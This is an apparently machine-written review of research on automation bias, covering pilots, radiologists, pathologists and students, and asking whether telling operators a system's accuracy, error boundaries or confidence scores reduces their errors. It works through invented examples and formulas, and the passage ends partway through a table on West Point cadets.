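# Disclosing the capabilities and limits of recommender systems to their operators, and the effect on automation bias

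## Recommender systems, operators and automation bias

A recommender system is a computer system that proposes a specific judgement or course of action to a person, who may accept or reject it. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, place it within the wider class of decision-support systems, some of which only simplify the options without recommending one. In medicine, a recommender may assign a mammogram to a category of suspicion. In air defence, it may identify a radar track as a hostile aircraft and propose engaging it. In a power station or chemical plant, it may trace an alarm to a leaking valve and propose closing it. Software that suggests films or products to shoppers is also called a recommender system, but it is a different subject.

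The operator is the person who receives the recommendation at work and makes the final decision, such as a radiologist or a control-room technician. Operators sometimes follow a recommendation that is wrong. A common remedy is disclosure, which means using any statement, display, document or training to inform operators what a system can do, how well it does it, and where it fails. A radiologist who knows that a program misreads one kind of tissue can examine that tissue more carefully. But some of the oldest experiments in the field are evidence against the assumption behind disclosure, which is that people follow bad advice because they do not know the system's limits.

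A gauge or a blood analyser gives a reading, and the person using it works out what the reading means. Current diagnostic software also supplies the interpretation. Sánchez (2026) treats this difference as basic in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Srivastava and Feigh describe the same shift with a standard four-step model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. The software observes, orients and often proposes the decision, which leaves the operator as a safety checkpoint near the end. They think this division of labour itself encourages over-reliance. This may be because an operator who never formed a judgement of the situation has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

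### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research on aviation with NASA. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, defines it through the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental short cut, is to accept the system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. This usually works, since most systems are right most of the time. When it fails, the operator either follows a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or misses a problem that the system did not flag (an omission error).

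Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a clear case of commission error among pilots flying simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the pilots' preparation, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

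These pilots apparently already knew what a disclosure would have told them. They stated the right rule on a questionnaire after the flight but had not applied it while flying. Their answers may overstate what they had in mind at the time, because people questioned after an event can be drawn to the textbook answer. But the reminder about the other five indicators came before the flight, and it made no visible difference.

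The cleanest early evidence on omission errors comes from students rather than pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the work with Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On six of 100 events, the aid failed to give a prompt, for instance when a gauge moved into its red zone. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

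In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid did more good than harm overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, against 83.7 for those who worked without it, so removing it would have been a poor remedy for over-reliance. On average, the students guessed that the aid gave notice of 81% of events, when it actually gave notice of 94%. They relied on it too much when it failed even though they underestimated it overall, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people over-rely on a system because they overestimate its accuracy. However, they made their guesses after the sessions, when they had already seen some failures. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and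 the map tended to make more errors.

Commission errors also occur in medical care, where more is at stake than in laboratory studies of students. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

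### Complacency, algorithm aversion and trust

Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. It concerns attention over time and doesn't necessarily lead to an error. A technician who ignores a pressure display for a whole shift has been complacent even if the pressure never moved. Automation bias is seen in an operator's decisions, and it can occur without complacency, because an operator may look at all the evidence and still discount whatever contradicts the system. Skitka ran separate studies on whether people who commit these errors fail to look, or look and then give the machine more weight. The answer affects what operators should be told, because those who don't look need a reason to do so, while those who look and discount what they see need to know which evidence to rely on.

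In practice, complacency and automation bias overlap. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and concluded that attention is also central to automation bias. Both occur in experts as well as novices. The review concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

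That verdict would rule out much of disclosure only if a remedy had to prevent automation bias entirely to be useful. A remedy that cut commission errors by a third would not do that, but it would still be well worth having.

People can also rely on a system too little. Algorithm aversion, a term from work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, is the rejection of a system's advice when that advice is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) attribute such under-reliance partly to a machine's past errors and people's inflated opinion of their own ability. Disclosing a system's failures could plausibly make under-reliance worse by giving operators more reasons to ignore its advice.

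Discussions of automation bias tend to conflate trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does with the system's output, and researchers measure it by recording behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the relation between the two is not linear, because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A doctor at the end of a night shift may distrust a program but accept its suggestion because checking would take ten minutes. The pilots in the simulator said they had little trust in a lone fire message, but they acted on it.

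A study that reports only a change in trust does not show whether operators made fewer errors. More trust is not necessarily an improvement, because operators should trust a system less where it is weak. The usual goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Measuring it takes four counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 recommendations, that 80 of them are right, and that an operator responds like this:

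| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (80)** | 76 (good advice used) | 4 (good advice lost) |
| **Advice is wrong (20)** | 12 (commission errors) | 8 (bad advice caught) |

The operator makes 12 commission errors and 84 appropriate decisions (76 + 8). If a training course emphasizes the system's failures and the operator responds by rejecting every recommendation, commission errors fall to zero. Judged by commission errors alone, the training would look like a complete success, even though the operator has rejected 80 good recommendations and appropriate decisions have dropped to 20.

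Few real operators would go that far. A milder version of the same thing is harder to spot:

| Operator's behaviour | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Appropriate decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disclosure | 76 | 12 | 84 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Becomes warier of all advice | 48 | 6 | 62 |
| Becomes warier only where the system is weak | 76 | 6 | 90 |

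An operator's commission errors fall by half whether the operator becomes warier of all advice or only of advice given where the system is weak. But the operator who is wary of all advice also rejects 28 good recommendations and ends up worse off than before the disclosure. To do better, an operator needs some idea of the error boundary, which a general warning does not provide. The error boundary is the line between the conditions in which a system is reliable and those in which it is not.

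Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the rate at which the operator follows right ones, and *b* the rate at which the operator follows wrong ones. The share of appropriate decisions is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). With *p* at 0.8, a fall of one percentage point in *a* cancels the gain from a fall of four points in *b*. General suspicion, which lowers both *a* and *b*, therefore does more harm when the system is more accurate.

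The formula simplifies real cases. It treats all errors as equally serious, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. It also ignores the possibility that an operator who rejects one wrong answer may choose another. The table covers omission errors only if one counts the absence of a recommendation as a recommendation to do nothing.

### How far wrong advice moves experts

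In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how wrong advice affected radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

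The researchers divided the radiologists by experience. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the radiological society that published the study, gives the group sizes below, and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the figures for experience.

| Radiologists | Number | Mean experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
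|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A typical inexperienced reader correctly graded two or three of the 12 images for which the system's suggestion was wrong, and a typical very experienced reader correctly graded five or six. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. Diagnostic Imaging reported that they rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, so deferring to it was reasonable given what they believed.

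The size of these effects is due in large part to the study's design. The experimenters chose the suggestions themselves rather than using an AI system, and, as Sánchez notes, they used the run of ten correct ones to establish the supposed system's credibility. The error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so their unaided accuracy is unknown. The gap of 60 percentage points in the inexperienced group presumably combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have been 50% accurate alone, about half of the gap would be benefit and half harm. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists, but weak evidence of how often it does so in a clinic.

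*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* supplies the missing comparison, though for a different task. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience appeared to protect readers more than it did in the mammography study, though both findings are based on only a handful of very experienced readers.

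Readers can err just as badly when the software marks nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. False prompts did comparatively little harm (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test set, so the drop should not be taken as a rate for routine screening. Still, the result suggests that an evaluation limited to commission errors can miss the greater danger of omission errors.

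*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias in 28 pathology experts who worked with a functioning AI model. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the model's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The researchers scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for one kind of DNA test.

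That design produced 560 aided estimates. In 67 of them, the expert abandoned an earlier judgement and sided with the model about the threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. Researchers call these harmful reversals negative consultations, and Goddard and colleagues proposed using them to measure automation bias in a 2012 systematic review. The measure is useful because the person has already shown they can get the answer without help. The 38 reversals are about 7% of the aided estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues compared with a range of 6% to 11% in the medical studies that Goddard's group reviewed.

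Seven per cent looks low next to the mammography results partly because the two studies used different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all aided estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert had initially been wrong, and a negative consultation could not occur in either case. Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy on wrong suggestions alone. The seven per cent may also overstate the model's effect, because no group in the pathology experiment repeated the task without the model. Visual estimates of tumour content vary a lot between pathologists, and some of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency between one sitting and the next.

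Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but the errors were larger under time pressure. Estimates in those cases missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

The model reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the model, they went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Whether the model helped therefore depends on how the estimate is used. A laboratory deciding whether a sample contains enough tumour for a DNA test needs the estimate to be on the correct side of the threshold.

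Rosbach and colleagues found the 28 experts reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The experts thus showed automation bias on some images and something close to algorithm aversion on others. A blunt warning about the model's errors might have prevented some of the 38 cases in which its advice overturned a correct judgement, but it might equally have prevented some of the 29 corrections.

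## What operators need to know about a system, and why knowing it might help

The pathologists needed a way to tell which of the model's estimates to doubt, so that they could keep its corrections and avoid the harmful reversals. Lee and See's review of research on why people rely on machines, *Trust in automation* (2004), divides what an operator can know about a system into purpose, process and performance.

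Purpose information describes why the designers built the system and how they meant it to be used. A program designed for routine breast screening, for instance, may do poorly on patients who have had surgery. Process information describes how the system works, including what data it takes in and how it turns that data into a recommendation. Performance information describes how well the system does, such as how often its past recommendations were right.

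Operators use what they know about how a system works, or what it is for, to guess how well it will perform. A technician who knows that a fault-finding program infers leaks from two pressure sensors can predict that it will go wrong when a sensor sticks, without having seen it fail. Guessing performance from purpose is riskier. A new operator usually has a description of what the system is for but no record of its performance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who read such a description began with a high level of trust. A manual that explains only a system's purpose could therefore raise trust before the operator has any evidence of accuracy.

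Trust can also be right on average and wrong in most situations. Suppose a radar classifier is excellent in clear conditions and poor in heavy clutter. An operator who trusts it moderately in both will rely on it too little in clear conditions and too much in clutter. Lee and See describe such trust as low in specificity, the degree to which trust follows the particular function in use and the current conditions. They advise designers to show how past performance depends on the situation.

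### One figure, a boundary, or a score for each case

Performance information comes at three levels of detail. The least detailed is a single accuracy figure for the whole system. The next is the system's reliability under different conditions, which amounts to describing the error boundary. The most detailed is a confidence score with each recommendation.

An invented example shows how much each level could help. An aid chooses between two possible diagnoses. It is right 95% of the time in ordinary cases, which make up 80% of the total, and 50% of the time in degraded cases, such as blurred scans. Out of 100 cases, it gets 76 + 10 = 86 right. The operator working alone is right 75% of the time in both kinds of case.

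| What the operator knows about the aid | Best policy | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Perhaps to ignore it | 75 |
| It is right 86% of the time overall | Always follow it | 86 |
| Its accuracy in each condition | Follow it in ordinary cases, decide alone in degraded ones | 91 |
| Its accuracy in each condition, plus a reliable confidence score for each degraded case | As above, but also follow it in degraded cases with high scores | 92 |

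An operator who knows only the aid's overall accuracy does best by following every recommendation, and so makes 14 commission errors in every 100 cases. An operator who forms a judgement first should still follow the aid when the two disagree, because the aid is right in 67% of those cases if their errors are independent. Such an operator is making the best use of the available information, although an observer who sees that they never overrule the aid might conclude that they have automation bias.

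Once the operator knows the error boundary, the best policy becomes following the aid in the 80 ordinary cases and deciding alone in the 20 degraded ones. The operator then gets 76 of the ordinary cases and 15 of the degraded cases right. Commission errors fall from 14 to 4, but the operator makes five mistakes when deciding alone.

The last row assumes that confidence scores identify five degraded cases in which the aid is right 95% of the time, leaving 15 in which it is right 35% of the time. The extra gain is only one case in 100 because operators can already use the boundary to separate most of the reliable cases from the unreliable ones. Scores would add more if the degraded conditions were harder to recognise.

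The five-point gain from knowing the boundary depends on some generous assumptions. One is that the operator is as accurate on degraded cases as on ordinary ones, although a blurred scan is often hard for people too. If the operator were right in 80% of ordinary cases and 55% of degraded ones, the unaided average would still be 75%, but knowing the boundary would raise overall accuracy only from 86% to 87%. An operator who did no better than the aid on degraded cases would gain nothing.

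Another assumption is that the operator can tell which kind of case is on the screen. Let *h* be the share of degraded cases that the operator recognises, and *f* the share of ordinary cases that the operator mistakes for degraded ones. The share of right decisions is then 0.86 + 0.05*h* − 0.16*f*. With *h* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.1, it is 88.4%. Even an operator who recognised every degraded case would lose the whole benefit by misjudging 31% of the ordinary ones. If an operator responds to a general warning by overruling the aid at random, *h* equals *f*, and the share of right decisions falls by 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in *f*.

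The example also assumes that all errors are equally serious and that the operator has time to make a judgement uninfluenced by the recommendation on the screen. Finally, it assumes that operators act on what they know, which the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator did not do.

### The same aid where targets are rare

A correct accuracy figure can still mislead, because how often a recommendation is right depends on how common the thing it reports is. Suppose an air-defence aid labels 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of friendly ones as hostile. Its accuracy is 95% whatever the mix of aircraft. But a crew needs to know how often a "hostile" label is right, and that depends heavily on the proportion of aircraft that are hostile.

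| | Half the aircraft are hostile | One in 1,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft observed | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Hostile aircraft labelled hostile | 475 of 500 | 95 of 100 |
| Friendly aircraft labelled hostile | 25 of 500 | 4,995 of 99,900 |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are right | 95% | 1.9% |

If π is the share of aircraft that are hostile, the share of "hostile" labels that are right is 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π)). The label multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). Even odds become 19 to 1, while odds of 1 to 999 become only 19 to 999.

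Where hostile aircraft are rare, the label is a good reason to look harder and a terrible reason to fire. The "friendly" label, meanwhile, is wrong for only five aircraft out of nearly 95,000. A crew with only the 95% figure has no way of knowing that the two labels deserve such different treatment. Wrong labels have cost lives: US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

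The calculation assumes that the aid performs equally well on each type of aircraft in both settings. This may be false, because the friendly traffic over a battlefield differs from the traffic over a peacetime airport. Even so, developers who use test data with many positive cases need to recalculate how often the system's alarms will be right in the setting where operators will use it. Hospitals face this problem with cancer-detection software, because most people who are screened do not have cancer.

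The format of the figure may matter too. Lee and See report that people assess risks differently when they see counts and specific instances instead of percentages. A crew may therefore respond more to "Of the last 5,090 hostile labels, 95 were right" than to "1.9%".

### Mistaken belief or missing attention

This arithmetic assumes that people make wrong decisions because they lack information, but researchers disagree about whether that is the main problem. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations of automation bias. On the overtrust account, people follow wrong advice because they overestimate the system's capabilities. On the cognitive-heuristic account, they follow it because accepting an answer takes less mental effort than working one out, whatever they believe about the system. A third possible cause is that people pay less attention, which is the focus of the review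 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

Some evidence favours the belief account. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet's group in which most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin before they had seen either at work. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil's group in which people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's earlier choices. Among participants who thought the stranger very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when an adviser they believed was an AI encouraged it. Advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. The AI label alone apparently made the advice more persuasive, though a game between strangers differs from work in a control room.

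Other findings are hard to explain by what people believe about the automation. Skitka's students missed events even though they underestimated how reliable their aid was. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's general readiness to trust automation. In one condition, the more trusting people detected 53.4% of the automation's failures and the less trusting only 18.7%, the reverse of what overtrust would predict. In monitoring studies that Lee and See compare, operators caught almost all failures when watching the automation was their only task, but missed many more when they had other work. Divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias either, because Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review that found it in single tasks such as reading electrocardiograms.

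The cause of automation bias may depend on how hard it is to check the system's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's early work, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice. All the relevant data in that task were easy to see. The link was weak in later work, and Skitka's group argued that vigilance and effort matter more than belief when information is harder to obtain.

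Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found support for both accounts in one experiment. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Requiring some participants to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made them more likely to accept wrong figures, which fits the effort account. But the strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than people who favoured automation, who accepted too many wrong figures.

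The evidence on effort is stronger than the evidence on attitudes, because Beck and colleagues assigned the extra step at random but could not assign attitudes. Sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read. A disclosure could also correct a mistaken estimate of one system's accuracy without changing a person's general liking for AI. Bonus pay for good performance had no consistent effect, which counts against the idea that people deliberately skip checks to save effort, unless the bonus was too small to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the experiment, lists both helping users form accurate expectations and addressing the mental short cuts as remedies.

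### Three ways to follow a wrong diagnosis

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded which evidence people consulted. These records came closer to showing what an operator was doing just before a mistake, which questionnaires and error rates cannot show. The researchers had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while doing two side tasks. For 42 of the students, an aid diagnosed each fault. The display hid sensor readings until the student clicked on them, so the researchers could see who had checked what. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses.

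The aid was right about every fault until late in the session, when it misdiagnosed one. The experimenters had told the students that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Still, 18 of the 42 students who used the aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without it, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Failure to check explains only some of these errors. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had for earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

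In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid. Their errors had three sources:

| Source of the commission error | What the student did | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cross-checking | Ordered the repair without opening all the necessary readings | 6 |
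| Looking but not seeing | Opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Discounting | Knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the actual reading was much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. Eleven errors are too few to give reliable proportions, and some students may have seen the true value and then remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect. But only one of the 11 students who made an error knowingly followed the aid against the evidence.

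The first experiment's warning gave students a reason to check, and on average they opened more than 90% of the readings they needed. But it did not indicate which diagnoses to doubt. The result is therefore evidence against relying on general warnings, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if operators knew the error boundary.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, an operator follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the operator has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise for the job could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort, which rules out a reading buried too deep to find in time.

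Incomplete cross-checking is a weak form of automation bias, and discounting is a strong form. Looking but not seeing does not fit either definition well. The operator has consulted the evidence, which rules out the weak form, but has not taken it in and so does not consciously decide to overrule it, as the strong form requires.

As an example of strong bias, Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 38 cases in which Rosbach's pathologists gave up a correct judgement for the model's wrong one. They consider the objection that an expert who is unsure of an estimate may reasonably defer to a system that usually does well, and that the pathology experiment did not control for confidence. They reply that whether trust is well calibrated depends on the system's real abilities, not on how confident its user feels. In their hypothetical example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy,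 then defers to an AI that rates the applicant high-risk, despite knowing that the AI's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's. The officer's lack of confidence does not excuse the decision, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case.

That seems right about the loan officer, who knew where the error boundary lay, but it is less convincing about the pathologists. An expert who could not tell good estimates from bad ones might have followed the same sensible rule every time they deferred, whether deferring corrected a mistake or introduced one. If we call the rule biased only when it leads to a mistake, we judge the operator by information they did not have. Disclosing the boundary would help such an expert and make it fairer to blame one who still defers.

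### What each account predicts

If mistaken beliefs about a system cause commission errors, an accurate description of the system should reduce those errors most among operators who had overestimated it. It should do little for people like the students in Skitka's study, who already underestimated their aid.

The effort account predicts that some disclosures will backfire. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, better AI gives the people working with it less reason to make an effort and stay attentive, so they can get worse results with a high-quality system than with a poorer one. Telling operators that a system is 95% accurate could have a similar effect, because they would expect most checks to find no errors.

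Describing the error boundary could help even if automation bias comes from operators saving effort, because each check becomes more likely to find an error. In the example of the two diagnoses, an operator who checks all 100 recommendations is looking for 14 errors, or about one in every seven checks, while one who checks only the 20 degraded cases is looking for ten, or one in every two. Manzey and colleagues found that small differences in effort affected behaviour. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but completed only 91.1% of the checks for the most complex ones.

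If the problem is inattention, what an operator learned a month ago may not help when making a decision. The students who looked but did not take in what they saw had already made the checks that would have been in a manual. Information would have to reach operators while they are deciding, perhaps as a mark on the doubtful recommendation, and make them look at the evidence differently. Jovchevski and colleagues propose prompts that make operators reconsider a recommendation, which would change how operators interact with the system as well as what information they receive.

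These causes can work together. Someone who believes that a system is almost never wrong has less reason to read a gauge closely, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats overtrust as a source of both complacency and automation bias, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. But beliefs can also change without a matching change in behaviour. In Manzey's second experiment, students who saw the aid fail early gradually regained their trust as it made about 20 correct diagnoses, yet they kept checking nearly every necessary reading. A useful test of disclosure therefore has to measure both operators' beliefs and their behaviour. If a disclosure corrects their estimates of a system's accuracy but they follow its wrong advice as often as before, mistaken belief was probably not the main cause.

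## Telling operators how accurate the system is overall

The simplest disclosure is one number for the whole system, such as "right on 90% of test cases". Sometimes operators are told only that the system has been extensively tested. Either disclosure could correct a mistaken belief about the system as a whole. An operator who thinks the system is nearly infallible has a reason to check it after learning that it errs in one case out of ten. But the operator can't tell from the number which cases to doubt, so the best policy in the earlier example of the two diagnoses was to follow every recommendation.

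Operators can also judge a system's accuracy from experience, which may not match the stated figure. Developers measure accuracy on test cases, and the cases on a ward or a radar screen may be harder. Operators who learn how the system's recommendations turned out have evidence about the cases that matter to them, though often not much. If a system is right 80% of the time, about one operator in five would see it get 14 or fewer of 20 cases right, an apparent accuracy of 70% or less. If it were right 90% of the time, about one in eight would see it get all 20 right. A sensible operator would therefore start from the stated figure, revise it slowly, and abandon it only when the system did too badly for bad luck to be a plausible explanation.

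### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people combine a model's stated accuracy with the accuracy they observe. They asked 1,994 online recruits to predict whether participants in 40 speed dates would want to see their dates again. For each date, people made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and could then change their own. The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same model predictions, so only the stated accuracy could explain differences between the groups. After 20 dates, a screen showed people their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

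Before they saw that screen, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. People told the model was 90% accurate still switched more than people told 60% after a perfect score, but the stated figure made no significant difference after a score of 55%. Ignoring the figure was reasonable in that case, because a system that is right 90% of the time would score 55% or lower on 20 cases less than once in 10,000 attempts. In a third experiment, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and they had some effect even after a score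 of 55%.

People also seemed to compare the model with themselves more than with its advertised accuracy. Those who had been told it was 95% accurate agreed with it more after seeing it score only 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try a task alone before they use a system, so that they can judge how much help they need.

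Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. They told participants that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and the model then scored 55% or 95% on the first 20 dates. On the other 20, every group saw the same answers from the model. People who had seen it score 95% switched to its answers more often than people who had seen it score 55%, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference between the two stated accuracies was only 0.19 standard deviations. Seeing the model do badly at first therefore made people less willing to take its later advice, which was right 80% of the time, although on their own they were right only 63% of the time.

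Speed dating is very different from radiology, and the participants used the model for less than an hour, whereas a professional may see thousands of recommendations from the same system. If the pattern holds in professional use, a stated accuracy figure should matter most when a system is new, or when operators rarely find out whether its recommendations were right.

### Which figure operators can use

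"Accuracy" can refer to several quantities. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three of them. Sixty university students kept simulated drones on course while looking for threats in photographs. An aid announced "Danger" when it detected a threat and was otherwise silent. Students had to leave the steering display to check the photographs.

One group learned the aid's overall accuracy. A second learned its predictive values, meaning how often an alarm was right and how often silence was right. The third learned its detection rates, meaning the share of threats that set off the alarm and the share of harmless scenes that did not. Developers and medical laboratories often quote detection rates, although, as in the air-defence example, these alone don't reveal how often an alarm is right. Each student used a less reliable aid and a more reliable one. These are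 the results for the less reliable aid:

| Figure the students received | Values | Silences accepted without checking | Detection accuracy | Combined score (maximum 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 46.5% | 84.1% | 10.58 |
| Predictive values | Alarm right 54%, silence right 92% | 83.9% | 86.0% | 10.97 |
| Detection rates | 87% of threats, 69% of harmless scenes | 37.7% | 85.1% | 9.93 |

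Students who knew the predictive values made far fewer checks when the aid was silent, which freed them to steer. Across both aids, the groups told the predictive values or overall accuracy outscored the group told the detection rates. This gain came from steering. Detection accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, so a better choice of figure saved effort without reducing errors. Every group received some figure, so the experiment can't show whether giving a figure is better than giving none.

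Du and colleagues treat accepting about 92% of silences as close to ideal, because silence was right 92% of the time. This is doubtful, because a student who decides to check 8% of silences can't know which 8% to choose. The best policy depends on the burden of a check and the harm of a missed threat. Students in the experiment lost five points for a miss, whereas the harm from a missed bomb at an airport would justify checking far more often.

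### Cadets and an "extensively tested" aid

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, described the system's accuracy in words instead of a number, and their participants were more like real operators. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet made ten identifications under a time limit of seven or ten seconds. The images were harder to read in the last five.

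After most answers, the cadet received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported that survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

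| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
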